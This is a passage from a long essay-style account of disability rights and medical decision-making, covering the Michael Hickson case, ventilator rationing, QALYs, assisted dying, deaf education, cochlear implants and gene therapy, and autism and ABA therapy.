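The first weeks after a spinal cord injury are a poor time to judge what a patient's life will be like. Weckwerth and colleagues questioned 75 patients in a German hospital who could not speak because they were on ventilators. The patients answered by looking at pictures on a screen that tracked their eyes. The 46 with spinal cord injuries felt more trapped and less optimistic than the other 29, but their overall mood was not significantly worse. Much of their distress may therefore have come from being in intensive care on a ventilator, although a study this small could have missed a moderate difference. The study also shows that doctors can sometimes question patients who seem unable to answer.

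### The death of Michael Hickson

In 2017 Michael Hickson, an insurance claims estimator with five children, had a cardiac arrest. He survived, but with quadriplegia and a brain injury that affected his sight, memory and speech. His wife, Melissa, applied to become his guardian, but one of his sisters opposed her, and a Texas court temporarily appointed an agency instead. In June 2020 he entered a hospital in Austin with pneumonia, sepsis and COVID-19.

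On 5 June a doctor told Melissa that the hospital would stop treating Hickson, her husband, and move him to hospice care. WHYY's *One man's COVID-19 death raises the worst fears of many people* describes her recording of the conversation. The doctor said of Hickson's quality of life that "he doesn't have much of one". Melissa asked if that was because he was paralysed with a brain injury, and the doctor answered, "Correct." The doctor later gave a different reason, that Hickson was too weak to survive on a more powerful ventilator. He said he had seen only three COVID-19 patients recover on one, and that they, unlike Hickson, were "walking and talking". Melissa did not want that ventilator either, but she wanted the hospital to try something, such as the antiviral drug remdesivir. Hickson died on 11 June.

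The hospital denied that his disability had anything to do with the decision. Its chief medical officer, DeVry Anderson, said that Hickson's organs were shutting down, that a team of specialists had concluded he could not survive further treatment, and that his guardian had agreed. Anderson said the doctor had misused the phrase "quality of life" and had meant that treatment would make Hickson suffer without helping him. Another part of the recording, reported by the Houston television station KHOU, gives this explanation some support, because the doctor talks about the burden of spending more than two weeks on a ventilator with lines and tubes in the body. But he never mentions the sepsis or the failing organs in the recording.

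The family's version appears in *Hickson v. St. David's Healthcare Partnership* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, 2026). They say that the hospital's own scoring on arrival gave Hickson a 70 percent chance of survival, that he was responding to antibiotics, and that he had recovered from a similar illness three months earlier. They also say that doctors stopped his food and fluids, and that when he improved three days later, staff questioned whether he still belonged in hospice but never resumed full treatment. At this stage the judges had to assume these claims were true, and no court has yet decided whether they are.

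A lower court had dismissed the family's discrimination claims because it thought a medical decision could never count as disability discrimination. The appeal judges disagreed, giving the example of a doctor who refuses flu medicine to a blind man only because he is blind. They sent the claims back to the lower court, where the family must still prove that Hickson's disability was the sole reason for stopping treatment.

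In its *Application for an Extension of Time* (2026), St. David's Healthcare Partnership asked the US Supreme Court to give it until 23 October to prepare an appeal. The hospital argues that anti-discrimination law does not apply when the disability is related to the illness being treated. Blindness, for example, is unrelated to flu, but Hickson's paralysis made him prone to the infections that brought him to hospital. This is a fair point about his chances of recovery, which a doctor has to consider, but it is no reason to think that his life would not have been worth living if he had recovered.

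The recording is strong evidence that the doctor counted Hickson's disability against treating him. It does not show that Hickson would have lived, or even that the hospital would have decided differently, if the doctor had disregarded his disability. Melissa says that nobody asked her husband what he wanted. His family says he could answer yes or no by moving his head, so if Melissa is right, the staff and the guardian neglected the best evidence they had about how he valued his life.

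### Rules for rationing ventilators

Both sides agree that the Austin hospital had enough room to treat Hickson. But in the spring of 2020, many American states were preparing for shortages, and some had written plans for deciding who would get a ventilator. Revenue Cycle Advisor's *OCR resolves complaint with Tennessee following revision to crisis standards of care* (2020) describes a complaint that people with dementia, traumatic brain injuries, advanced neuromuscular disease or metastatic cancer could have lost access to ventilators under Tennessee's plan.

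Disability organisations filed nearly a dozen complaints against such plans, according to the Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund's *Resolution of Federal Civil Rights Complaint Raises the Bar* (2020). On 28 March the federal health department's civil rights office warned hospitals not to give disabled or older people the lowest priority for care. Alabama withdrew its policy on 8 April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *HHS-OCR Complaint of Alabama Disabilities Advocacy Program*. Pennsylvania changed its scoring system later that month, and Tennessee revised its plan by the end of June.

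The people Virginia sterilized had far less success. In 2020 disability organisations had experienced lawyers, an anti-discrimination law that their movement had fought to have enforced, and a federal office that could threaten a hospital's funding. They also acted before most of the plans could do harm.

For the same reason, the complaints are not evidence that anyone lost a ventilator because of a disability, though the activists did demonstrably change the written rules. The plans were guidelines for an emergency that might never come. Alabama's dated from 2010, and JD Supra's *HHS OCR Announces Resolution of First COVID-19 Civil-Rights Investigations* reports that the state agreed to say publicly that it was not in effect.

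Some of those rules were easier to defend than others. If two patients need the last ventilator, giving it to the one more likely to survive will save more lives over time, and advanced cancer may lower a patient's chances. But dementia or an intellectual disability does not by itself stop a ventilator from working. The same mistake can be harder to notice in a point system. If patients lose points for being unable to speak, a woman who has never been able to speak will look sicker than she is.

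### Putting a number on a year of life

Health economists put explicit numbers on quality of life to help decide which treatments are worth paying for. A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is a year of life multiplied by a weight, where 1 means full health and 0 means a state as bad as being dead. One way to find the weight is to ask people how much life they would give up to be healthy. Someone who thinks ten years on a ventilator are as good as seven in full health gives life on a ventilator a weight of 0.7.

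A treatment's cost per QALY depends on whom the economist asks to rate the patient's quality of life. Suppose the public gives life on a ventilator a weight of 0.3, people who live on one give it 0.7, and a $1,000,000 treatment would let a woman live for twenty more years on a ventilator. She gains 20 × 0.3 = 6 QALYs by the public's weight, at about $167,000 each, or 20 × 0.7 = 14 QALYs by the patients' weight, at about $71,000 each. An insurer that pays up to $100,000 per QALY would cover the treatment only if it used the patients' weight. These weights are invented, and real gaps may be smaller, as in the 1978 dialysis survey.

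Using the patients' weight makes a cure look less valuable, although it seems the obvious remedy. Suppose another $1,000,000 treatment would restore the woman to full health, and she would live for twenty years with or without it.

| Treatment costing $1,000,000 | Public weight (0.3) | Patient weight (0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty more years on a ventilator | 6 QALYs, $167,000 each | 14 QALYs, $71,000 each |
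| A cure, with twenty years to live either way | 14 QALYs, $71,000 each | 6 QALYs, $167,000 each |

The higher disabled people rate their lives, the less value economists will place on a cure. Someone who wants both life-saving treatment and a cure has reason to rate her life highly to get the treatment and poorly to get the cure.

Even the quality weight that patients give leaves her at a disadvantage. For the same $1,000,000, the insurer could give someone else twenty years in full health, or 20 QALYs at $50,000 each. The philosopher John Harris called this double jeopardy, because a person who is already unlucky enough to be disabled then has a weaker claim to be kept alive. Raising her weight to 1 would remove the disadvantage, but it would also imply that curing her does no good. An economist could instead count every added year of life equally and use the weights only to value improvements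 in health. But a drug that adds a year of agony would then get as much credit for extending life as one that adds a year in good health.

### Disabled people on both sides of the assisted dying debate

Not Dead Yet, an organisation of disabled people opposed to assisted suicide, opened a fact sheet, *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'* (Gill, 1999), with the emergency staff's mistaken predictions. The sheet was aimed at "Kevorkian and others"; Jack Kevorkian was an American doctor who helped people to die. It is good evidence that a severely disabled person can have a life worth living, but it is selective. For example, it omits the large 1990 survey that found much more dissatisfaction among disabled people than among others. The fact that most people with an injury are content also doesn't show that someone who wants to die is mistaken about his own life.

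In Britain, opponents of assisted dying won two votes in 2026. The Scottish Parliament rejected a bill to legalise it by 69 votes to 57 on 17 March, as CMS's *End of the road?* records. A bill for England and Wales passed the House of Commons in 2025, but members of the House of Lords proposed more than 1,200 amendments and it ran out of time, according to the Institute for Government, a think tank. The Labour MP Lauren Edwards brought it back, and the Commons rejected it by 286 votes to 270 on 11 September 2026. That count comes from *British Parliament Defeats Bill to Legalize Assisted Suicide* (2026) by LifeNews, a site that campaigns against assisted dying.

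Disabled opponents argue that people cannot choose freely between life and death when they lack what they need to live. After an early vote in favour of the first bill, Disability Rights UK's *DR UK's Statement on Passing of Assisted Dying Bill* (2024) pointed to underfunded care and a shortage of accessible housing. This argument persuaded at least one politician, the Labour MP Vicky Foxcroft, who had voted to legalise assisted dying in 2015 but then spent four years as her party's spokesperson on disability and talked to hundreds of disabled people. In a speech reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), she told the Commons that she now opposed legalisation. Cases like that of McAfee, who changed his mind once he had help, make the opponents' argument convincing.

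Supporters answer that the British bills covered only people who were terminally ill, so a paralysed man with decades to live would not have qualified. Opponents doubt that such a limit would last, and they have some reason to, because Canada legalised assisted dying in 2016 for people whose natural death was reasonably foreseeable, then dropped that condition in 2021. But Canada dropped it after two disabled people challenged it in court. In 2019 Jean Truchon, who had cerebral palsy, and Nicole Gladu, who had lasting effects from polio, persuaded a Quebec court that the condition violated their rights. In England, Tony Nicklinson, who was almost completely paralysed after a stroke, asked the High Court to let a doctor end his life. He lost in August 2012, refused food, and died within days.

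Truchon, Gladu and Nicklinson relied on the principle that disabled people should decide how to live their own lives, which the Le Court residents had applied to bedtimes. It is hard to accept that principle and then tell Nicklinson that he must go on living for his own good. Most disabled opponents instead argue that a law allowing his death would put pressure on other people who are poor, lonely or afraid of being a burden. Restricting him to protect others is not paternalism. Whether the restriction is justified depends largely on how many people would die under such pressure and how well safeguards could protect them, neither of which a vote in Parliament can establish.

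Some activists have looked for a position between the two sides. Gerhart and Corbet quote Marilyn Golden, who wrote that people should have every available disability resource, "both psychological and material", before making such a decision. Gerhart and Corbet wanted people with new injuries to hear from others who had lived with the same injury for years. They also thought some would still find life unbearable, and that the law must protect their option to die.

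## Deaf people, sign language and cochlear implants

Most deaf children have hearing parents, and many of those parents have never met a deaf adult when they learn that their baby is deaf. They turn to experts, and for about a century most experts told them that the child should learn to speak and should not sign. Deaf adults objected from the beginning, and later research largely supported them. In the 1990s deaf leaders also opposed the cochlear implant, a device that gives many deaf children useful hearing, but the evidence mostly did not support their opposition.

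### The vote at Milan

An international congress on educating deaf children met in Milan in September 1880. Most of its 164 delegates were Italian or French, and only one, the American teacher James Denison, was deaf. Some schools then taught in signs, while others taught children to speak and read lips, an approach called oralism. The delegates resolved, by 160 votes to 4, that speech was incontestably superior to signs for returning deaf people to society and giving them a command of language. In a second resolution, they declared that signing alongside speech harmed both speech and precise thinking, so schools should use speech alone.

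The aim was kind, since a deaf man who can speak can talk to his employer, his neighbours and his own mother. But the evidence was poor. The organisers showed the delegates pupils from Milan's schools who answered questions aloud, and sceptics suspected that some had rehearsed, or had learned to talk before they lost their hearing. A child who goes deaf at six already knows a spoken language, while a child born deaf has to work one out from lip movements, which look the same for "pat", "bat" and "mat".

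Schools were already moving towards oralism, and the vote gave the movement authority. In *Forbidden Signs* (1996), the historian Douglas Baynton estimates that American schools taught about 40 percent of their deaf pupils without signs by 1900, and about 80 percent by the end of the First World War. Deaf teachers lost their jobs because they could not teach speech. The British Deaf Association says schools in Britain punished children for signing, sometimes physically. Pupils went on signing in the dormitories, where children with deaf parents taught the others.

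The psychologist Reuben Conrad later tested British deaf pupils and reported in *The Deaf School Child* (1979) that at 15 or 16 they typically read about as well as hearing nine-year-olds. Strangers could not understand the speech of most profoundly deaf pupils, and after years of training they read lips no better than hearing children who had never practised. Oralism had failed by its own standard, but it was not the only cause of poor reading. American deaf pupils' reading scores stayed low after many schools brought signs back in the 1970s. Many teachers at those schools signed badly, or signed English word by word.

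Deaf people protested, but they had no power over the schools. The National Association of the Deaf's *Standing Our Ground* (2026) describes the association as a response to Milan, although its founding convention met in Cincinnati in late August 1880, shortly before the congress opened. In 1913 George Veditz, a former president of the association, made a film in sign language pleading for the language to be preserved. In 2010 the successors of the Milan organisers rejected the resolutions and expressed regret.

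### Bell's warning about deaf marriages

Alexander Graham Bell, whose mother and wife were deaf, taught deaf pupils before he invented the telephone, and he spent much of the fortune it brought him on promoting speech among deaf people. In 1883 he presented a paper to the National Academy of Sciences, *Memoir upon the Formation of a Deaf Variety of the Human Race*. He had found the same surnames recurring among deaf pupils in school records, and he noted how often deaf people married each other. He warned that if this continued, a deaf variety of the human race would form.

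Alexander Graham Bell blamed boarding schools, deaf teachers and sign language for bringing deaf people together. He considered a law against marriages between people born deaf but doubted it would work well. He preferred to scatter deaf children among hearing ones, teach them to speak, and stop hiring deaf teachers. He did not call for sterilization, which many American states later imposed on other people.

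A research bureau that Bell founded then helped pay for the study that undermined his warning. Edward Allen Fay, a professor at what is now Gallaudet University, collected records of more than 4,000 marriages. He reported in 1898 that fewer than one in ten of the marriages with known children had produced a deaf child. Marriages between two deaf people were no more likely to produce one than marriages between a deaf person and a hearing person. Variants in many genes can cause deafness, and a child usually needs two faulty copies of the same gene to be deaf, so two deaf parents often have only hearing children.

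Bell was partly right about heredity. In 2008 Kathleen Arnos and colleagues compared Fay's families with those of modern Gallaudet alumni and estimated that the share of deaf couples who could have only deaf children had risen more than fivefold in a century, probably because deaf people kept marrying each other. But whether anyone should have tried to prevent this depends on how bad it is to be deaf, which Bell could not learn from surnames in a school register.

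### Stokoe and the case for a Deaf culture

William Stokoe, a hearing scholar of English literature, came to teach at Gallaudet in 1955. Most educators thought American Sign Language, or ASL, was mime or broken English, and so did many deaf people who used it. In *Sign Language Structure* (1960), Stokoe showed that signers build each sign from a limited set of parts that mean nothing by themselves: the shape of the hand, where it is, and how it moves. An open hand means "mother" when the thumb touches the chin and "father" when it touches the forehead. Changing one part makes a different word, just as changing one sound turns "pat" into "bat". In 1965 he and two deaf colleagues, Dorothy Casterline and Carl Croneberg, published a dictionary that arranged signs by these parts instead of by their English translations.

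Later linguists worked out the grammar of ASL. For example, a signer can show who gave something to whom by moving the verb from one point in space to another. Deaf children of deaf parents learn ASL in much the same stages as hearing children learn speech, and a stroke in the left half of the brain can disrupt signing just as it can disrupt speech. These findings refuted the Milan delegates' belief that signs were a vague substitute for language, but not their belief that a deaf person who can speak will find it easier to live among hearing people.

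Deaf people had long insisted that signing was a language, but research by Stokoe, a hearing academic, did most to persuade other academics. Some of his deaf colleagues at first thought the project absurd. The correction of experts' views therefore came partly from within their own professions, although it depended on deaf signers. Deaf activists then used it politically.

They used it mainly to argue that signing deaf people share a culture as well as a language, with their own schools, clubs, theatre, humour and history. Writers often use a capital D for members of this culture, so a man who loses his hearing at 70 is deaf but not Deaf. Few members inherit the culture from their parents, which is unusual for a minority. According to the British Deaf Association, over 90 percent of British deaf children have hearing parents. Most of these children can learn a sign language only from people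 outside the family, which is why deaf adults care so much about schools.

### A week at Gallaudet

Gallaudet, a university for deaf students in Washington, D.C., was chartered in 1864. By early 1988 it had never had a deaf president. Its trustees, 17 hearing and four deaf, were choosing among three finalists for the post. Two were deaf: I. King Jordan, a dean who had lost his hearing at 21 in a motorcycle accident, and Harvey Corson, who ran a school for deaf children in Louisiana. The third, Elisabeth Zinser, was a hearing university administrator who did not know sign language.

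On Sunday 6 March the trustees announced that they had chosen Zinser. Students marched to the hotel where the board was meeting. The board's chair, Jane Spilman, reportedly told them that deaf people were not ready to function in a hearing world. She denied saying so and blamed the interpreting.

On Monday morning students blocked the gates with cars and buses and let the air out of the tyres. Staff could not get in, and the university closed. The protesters, who called their campaign Deaf President Now, made four demands:

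1. Zinser must resign, and the board must appoint a deaf president.
2. Spilman must resign.
3. Deaf people must make up at least 51 percent of the board.
4. Nobody must suffer reprisals for protesting.

The board refused. On Wednesday the faculty voted overwhelmingly to support the students, and the student leader Greg Hlibok debated Zinser on national television. Jordan had publicly accepted her appointment, but on Thursday he joined the protest. Zinser resigned that night. On Friday about 2,500 people marched to the Capitol, and on Sunday 13 March the board met the remaining demands. Spilman resigned, Jordan became president, and the board promised a deaf majority among the trustees and no reprisals.

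The protest succeeded because the students could shut down the university and the board had no good way to reopen it. Police would have had to drag deaf students from the gates in front of television cameras, near the Congress that supplied most of Gallaudet's money. The board could also give in quickly because it had already judged two deaf candidates good enough to interview. Children whom schools had punished for signing had none of these advantages.

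The students won, but nobody can know whether Zinser would have been the better president. In 2006 the trustees chose Jane Fernandes, who was born deaf but grew up speaking and learned to sign at 23. Protesters shut the campus again, objecting to her leadership and to how the board had picked her. She thought some people considered her not deaf enough. The board withdrew the appointment. Being able to close a campus gives protesters a strong check on trustees, whether or not the protesters are right.

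### The cochlear implant

In most people who are born deaf, the hair cells of the cochlea, the spiral organ of the inner ear, do not turn sound into nerve signals. A cochlear implant partly replaces them. A microphone behind the ear picks up sound, and a processor divides it into bands from low to high pitch and sends the result through the skin to a receiver under the scalp. The receiver passes small currents to a row of electrodes inside the cochlea. Nerve fibres near the entrance of the cochlea carry high notes and those deeper in carry low ones, so the choice of electrode roughly determines the pitch the person hears.

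Hearing through a cochlear implant is much cruder than natural hearing, because about twenty electrodes replace thousands of hair cells and their currents spread. *Treating Hearing Loss*, a review of the field, reports that implants have given partial hearing to more than a million people since the 1980s. Most can follow speech well in a quiet room but struggle with noise and pitch. Nearly 20 percent get unsatisfactory results, for unclear reasons.

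In June 1990 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved an implant for children aged two and over. In 1991 the National Association of the Deaf condemned the decision as scientifically, procedurally and ethically unsound. It objected that the FDA had not consulted deaf people, and that nobody knew how the operation would affect children's language, emotions and social lives in the long run. Both complaints were fair. Researchers had followed few implanted children for long. Many activists went further and called the operation an assault on deaf children and their culture.

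By 2000 implants had improved, and many families, including some deaf ones, had chosen them. The association then issued a new statement, in which it accepted implants as one tool among several and recognised parents' right to make an informed choice. It still denied that implants cure deafness and urged parents to raise implanted children with sign language too.

### Who may choose for a deaf baby

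The cultural objection to implanting young children has three premises:

1. People who sign form a linguistic and cultural minority.
2. A child born deaf belongs to that minority from birth.
3. It is wrong to operate on a minority's healthy children to make them fit into the majority.

The linguists' work supports the first premise. Harlan Lane, a hearing psychologist, and Ben Bahan, a deaf scholar, defended the second in 1998, arguing that a child who cannot hear will naturally grow into a visual language. But a newborn has no language yet, and a deaf baby in a hearing family has grandparents, neighbours and perhaps a religion that also have some claim to be her culture. The third premise, that the child is healthy, assumes that deafness is a mere difference rather than a loss, and parents who want the operation deny this. The Deaf community would suffer if few children joined it, but that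 does not give it a right to any particular child.

Supporters of implants often appeal to what the philosopher Joel Feinberg called a child's right to an open future. On this view, parents should protect the important choices their child will want to make as an adult. Deafness closes some careers and makes it harder to talk to most people. An implant keeps more of these possibilities open, and a teenager who dislikes hers can take off the processor, though the surgery can destroy whatever natural hearing the ear had left. Deaf critics answer that a child who grows up without signing also loses something, because adults rarely learn a new language as well as people who grew up with it. Both points are right, and together they support giving the child both an implant and sign language.

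Law and custom let parents choose medical treatment for a young child, as long as the choice is reasonable and they understand it. Critics mostly question whether parents understand the choice. Rebecca Mansell, chief executive of the British Deaf Association, says that professionals rarely mention sign language when they diagnose a deaf child, and that some still tell parents not to sign. A mother who has heard only from surgeons has not made a fully informed choice. The parents' right to choose also protects deaf parents who refuse implants. In 2002 a Michigan judge declined to order implants for two deaf boys in foster care because their deaf mother objected, although the judge thought the boys would benefit.

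Some opponents proposed waiting until children could decide for themselves. But the brain learns to make sense of sound most easily in the first few years, when children are too young to consent to surgery. Someone born deaf who gets a first implant at 15 will probably never understand speech as well as if they had received it as a toddler. If early implants do work better, waiting is also a decision that someone else makes for the child.

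### What implanted children achieved

John Niparko and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Spoken Language Development in Children Following Cochlear Implantation*. For three years, they followed 188 deaf children who received implants before the age of five at six American centres, and 97 hearing children of similar ages. On a standard test, the implanted children's understanding of speech rose by 10.4 points a year, compared with the 5.4 predicted from their scores before surgery. For each year earlier that a child got the implant, the yearly gain was about 1.1 points larger. Children also did better if they had more hearing beforehand, richer parents, or parents who talked and played with them more responsively.

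After three years the average implanted child still lagged behind hearing children. The study also had no comparison group of similar deaf children without implants, so Niparko and colleagues estimated how the children would otherwise have progressed by comparing the scores of younger and older children before surgery. Their estimate could be somewhat off, but the error would have to be very large to explain why the children improved nearly twice as fast as estimated. The study measured only spoken language, so its scores did not reflect a child's fluency in ASL.

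Ann Geers and colleagues (2017) studied whether signing helps or hinders speech in *Early Sign Language Exposure and Cochlear Implantation Benefits*. They followed 97 children who received implants by about the age of three. Some parents never signed with them, some stopped within a year or so of the implant, and some continued for at least three years. The groups were similar before surgery. By the end of primary school, more than 70 percent of the children whose parents never signed had spoken language normal for their age, compared with 39 percent of those whose parents signed for three years or more. Listeners understood 70 percent of what children who had not been exposed to signing said, and 51 percent of what those who had been exposed said.

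Geers and colleagues concluded that parents' signing had brought no advantage, as oralists had predicted, but the study does not show that signing did harm. Parents had more reason to keep signing if their child was struggling to speak, so slow speech may have caused the longer signing. Similar scores before the operation do not rule this out, because nobody knew then how well each child's implant would work. The study also counted parents who used a few signs while speaking English as using "sign language", and it did not measure how well the children could sign. The results are still evidence against telling hearing parents that the signing most of them manage will improve their child's speech.

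### Language deprivation

Critics of Geers thought she had asked too narrow a question. Children who reach school age without being fluent in any language, spoken or signed, may never fully acquire one, and may have lifelong trouble with learning and relationships. Researchers call this language deprivation. It is rare among hearing children except in cases of extreme neglect, but it can happen to a deaf child with loving parents who are waiting for speech to come.

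In *Linguistic ability and early language exposure* (2002), Rachel Mayberry and colleagues published some of the best evidence that learning a language early, whether signed or spoken, helps people learn another one later. They tested deaf adults who had learned ASL at school age. Those who had spoken English before they went deaf were good at ASL, while those who had grown up with almost no language were much worse. In English, deaf adults who had signed from infancy did about as well as hearing people who had learned it as a second language, and adults who had lacked any early language again did poorly. Early signing had evidently prepared people to learn English, which the Milan delegates would not have expected.

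This does not prove that implanted children need ASL, because an implant gives many of them a spoken language early enough. But parents cannot tell in advance whether an implant will work badly for their child, and even when it works well, the child needs time to learn to follow speech. Signing would protect the child from going without a language in the meantime.

Hearing parents do not need to be fluent in ASL before they start signing with their deaf child. Naomi Caselli and colleagues (2021) found that deaf children of hearing parents learned ASL vocabulary at a normal rate if they were exposed to ASL by six months of age. Those parents had sought out ASL early and may have been unusually committed. In 2014, Kathryn Davidson and colleagues found that five implanted children with deaf, signing parents did as well in English as hearing children of deaf parents. Five children are too few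 to settle the matter, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that fluent signing stops implanted children from learning to speak. No one has run a randomized trial of implants with and without good ASL teaching, and few parents would agree to let random assignment decide how they talk to their child.

The deaf leaders who expected implants to do little for children born deaf were wrong. Those who predicted that implanted children would grow up unhappy, belonging to neither the deaf nor the hearing world, were also mostly wrong. In 2010, Betty Loy and colleagues found that implanted children rated their quality of life about as highly as hearing children did. The worry about safety was better founded. A 2003 federal study of 4,264 American children with implants found that 26 had caught bacterial meningitis, far more than expected. Much of the risk came from one electrode design,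 which its maker had already withdrawn.

Surgeons and journalists who called the implant a cure were wrong as well, and those who told parents to avoid signing had much weaker evidence than they claimed. The association's 2000 position, which accepted implants and urged families to sign too, has held up better than its 1991 condemnation of implants or the oralists' advice.

### Gene therapy for otoferlin deafness

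Gene therapy is now another option for children who are deaf because both of their copies of a gene called OTOF are faulty. These children cannot make otoferlin, a protein that hair cells need to pass signals to the nerve, but the rest of the ear is usually intact. A surgeon infuses harmless viruses into the cochlea to deliver a working copy of the gene, which is split between two viruses because it is too long for one. Only about 50 babies a year are born with this kind of deafness in the United States.

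*DB-OTO Gene Therapy for Inherited Deafness* (2025) reports on 12 profoundly deaf children, none of whom could have heard a petrol lawn mower. After 24 weeks, nine could hear sounds of 70 decibels or quieter, which is generally good enough to avoid an implant. Six could hear soft speech without a hearing aid, and three had normal hearing. The study had no comparison group, but profound deafness of this kind does not go away by itself, so the treatment almost certainly caused the change.

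A larger Chinese trial treated 42 people aged from under one to 32 and followed them for up to two and a half years. *Comorbid Auditory and Visual Dysfunction*, a review, reports that 38 of them recovered hearing. Mass General Brigham's *Hearing Restoration From Gene Therapy for Inherited Deafness Lasts Years* adds that their understanding of speech improved and that the treatment caused no serious side effects. Young children gained the most. Two of the three adults regained some hearing, though less than the children.

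On 23 April 2026 the FDA approved the treatment the 12 children had received, now named Otarmeni. By then the trial had enrolled 24 children, and 16 of the 20 whom researchers could assess had improved. The approval is provisional, and the FDA may require the drug's maker, Regeneron, to show that the hearing lasts and that it improves speech and quality of life. Regeneron said it would supply the drug free in the United States, and in August a Milwaukee hospital became the first to give the approved treatment, to two children, according to WVBO-FM's *Children's Wisconsin first in nation to provide gene therapy* (2026). The European Medicines Agency has accepted an application for accelerated review, according to Hearing Review's *EMA Accepts Otarmeni Gene Therapy for OTOF-Related Hearing Loss for Review*.

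A comparison with the cochlear implant is missing. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Preservation of Distortion Product Otoacoustic Emission After Cochlear Implantation in Children*, note that early implantation has well-established benefits, while the long-term effect of gene therapy on speech and language is still unclear. The order of treatment also matters, because Otarmeni is not approved for an ear that already has an implant, but a child can still have an implant after gene therapy fails, according to *Sound effects*, a commentary on the trials. That is a reason to try gene therapy first, provided the child does not spend a year without any language while her parents wait for the result.

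Deaf organisations have disagreed about gene therapy for deafness. In May 2026 the National Association of the Deaf said that it firmly opposed using gene therapy to alter hearing status, and compared attempts to eliminate deafness with eugenics. It wants deaf people to be involved in every phase of the research, and parents to be told about deaf life as well as medicine. In 2024 the British Deaf Association called for a full discussion, with deaf people at its centre, before the therapy is widely used. But in *Medical advancements in genetics and interventions to prevent or reduce hearing loss* (2024), the National Deaf Children's Society, a British charity for deaf children and their families, recognises families' right to use such treatments.

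Gallaudet's position is closer to the American association's statement of 2000 than to its statement of 2026. Gallaudet University's *Human Diversity & Our Shared Future* insists that deaf people should lead decisions about their future, but it respects every family's right to make an informed choice and acknowledges that some deaf people welcome the gene therapy while others see it as a threat. It explains that the therapy adds a gene to cells in the ear without changing the DNA that a child will pass on. A treated girl could still have a deaf baby, so the comparison with eugenics is weak for Otarmeni. The comparison would be stronger for editing embryos or for any treatment that officials pressed on unwilling parents.

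The demand for better information is much more convincing than the opposition to the treatment. Hearing parents still often learn about deafness only from doctors, and the history of oralism shows how harmful that can be. But deaf leaders also misjudged the implant in 1991, and a gene therapy that works could give a child better hearing than an implant does. However, a child treated with gene therapy cannot later choose to be deaf again, whereas a teenager who dislikes her implant can take off the processor, and this difference supports the association's position.

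The next treatments will affect many more people. In August 2026 doctors treated the first child in a trial of gene therapy for GJB2, the most common genetic cause of deafness in North America and Europe. Gallaudet University plans a nationwide survey of opinion on gene therapy, which should show how many deaf Americans share their national association's opposition.

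## Autistic self-advocates, behavioural therapy and the search for a cure

Autism is a lifelong condition that affects how people communicate, relate to others and respond to sights and sounds. Jim Sinclair's *Don't Mourn for Us* (1993) is probably the most influential text of the autistic self-advocacy movement. Sinclair, who is autistic, wrote it as a talk for parents at a conference in Toronto. Many parents then thought of autism as a shell with a normal child trapped inside, and Sinclair told them that there was no such child.

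Sinclair argued that autism colours every sensation, thought and feeling, so nobody could remove it and leave the same person behind. On this view, a mother who wishes her son were not autistic is wishing for a different son. Sinclair accepted that her grief is real, but held that she is grieving for the child she expected and should do so away from her son.

Growing up also changes how people perceive, think and feel, yet nobody concludes that parents lose their children that way, so the argument about identity is too broad. A treatment that enabled a silent four-year-old boy to speak would change his life enormously without obviously replacing him. But the advice to parents does not depend on the argument, because a child who keeps hearing that his parents long for somebody else may well be hurt by it. Sinclair also acknowledged that some autistic children will never speak and will need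 full-time care all their lives.

Ari Ne'eman and Scott Michael Robertson, both autistic, founded the Autistic Self Advocacy Network in 2006. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia, they did so because autistic people had no part in national discussions about autism, and most people in those discussions assumed that researchers should look for a cure. The network adopted the slogan "nothing about us without us". In December 2007 it organised complaints against a New York University clinic whose posters imitated ransom notes, as if autism had kidnapped a child. The clinic withdrew the posters within three weeks. It was much harder to change how therapists treated autistic children or what researchers studied.

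### What the self-advocates objected to

Much of the criticism concerns the goal of making autistic children look normal. Therapists have taught children to make eye contact, keep their hands still and stop rocking. Many autistic adults say that eye contact distracts or distresses them. In a 2019 study of 32 autistic adults by Steven Kapp and colleagues, many said that repetitive movements such as hand-flapping helped them cope with noise or strong emotion. A therapist who stops a child flapping may therefore take away a way of coping without replacing it. Autistic adults who did more to hide their autism also reported more suicidal thoughts and behaviour in a 2018 survey by Sarah Cassidy and colleagues. The survey cannot show which caused which, or whether therapy had taught them to hide their autism.

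Self-advocates object to the methods as well. Some therapists used to slap or shout at children, and a few programmes used electric shocks. Even a therapist who only gives rewards may control a child's favourite toys and snacks for many hours a week. Critics fear that a child who always has to comply will later find it hard to refuse an abusive adult.

Autistic self-advocates also object that funders spend far more on the causes of autism and possible cures than on housing, jobs, communication aids and other help for autistic people alive today. In The Transmitter's *Questions for Ari Ne'eman*, Ne'eman argues that autistic adults should be partners in research, not only its subjects.

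Objections to a therapy's methods need different evidence from objections to its goals, because a gentle therapist might still teach a pointless skill, and a harsh one might teach a child something useful, such as not running into traffic.

### One teaching trial

Applied behaviour analysis, or ABA, tries to change what people do by changing what happens just before and just after they do it. Suppose a therapist wants to teach the word "cup" to a three-year-old who does not speak. One trial might run as follows:

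1. She puts a cup and a shoe on the table and says, "Touch cup."
2. If the boy does nothing, she guides his hand to the cup.
3. As soon as he touches it, she praises him and lets him play with a spinning top for ten seconds.
4. She writes down how much help he needed, waits a few seconds, swaps the cup and the shoe, and starts again.

Over many trials she helps him less, first guiding his hand, then nudging his elbow, then only glancing at the cup. If he touches the shoe, he gets no top, and she gives him more help on the next trial. Once he is right nine times out of ten for several days, she moves on to another word. She also has him practise "cup" with his father, in the kitchen, and with cups he has not seen before, because some children learn only to touch the red cup on the therapist's table.

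A therapist can use the same four steps to teach a child to ask for a drink or to sit with his hands in his lap, so the technique does not settle the dispute about goals.

### Lovaas's 19 children

The psychologist Ole Ivar Lovaas did more than anyone else to make applied behaviour analysis (ABA) the standard treatment for young autistic children. In the 1960s, at the University of California, Los Angeles, he used slaps and electric shocks on autistic children, some of whom injured themselves badly. He told an interviewer in 1974 that such children were people in the physical but not the psychological sense, and that a therapist had to build the person. He believed he was rescuing children whom other professionals had given up on, and many of their parents agreed.

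In *Behavioral Treatment and Normal Educational and Intellectual Functioning in Young Autistic Children* (1987), Lovaas reported on 19 children who began treatment before the age of four. Student therapists worked one to one with each child for more than 40 hours a week over at least two years. Another 19 children got ten hours a week or less, and Lovaas took a second comparison group of 21 from another researcher's study.

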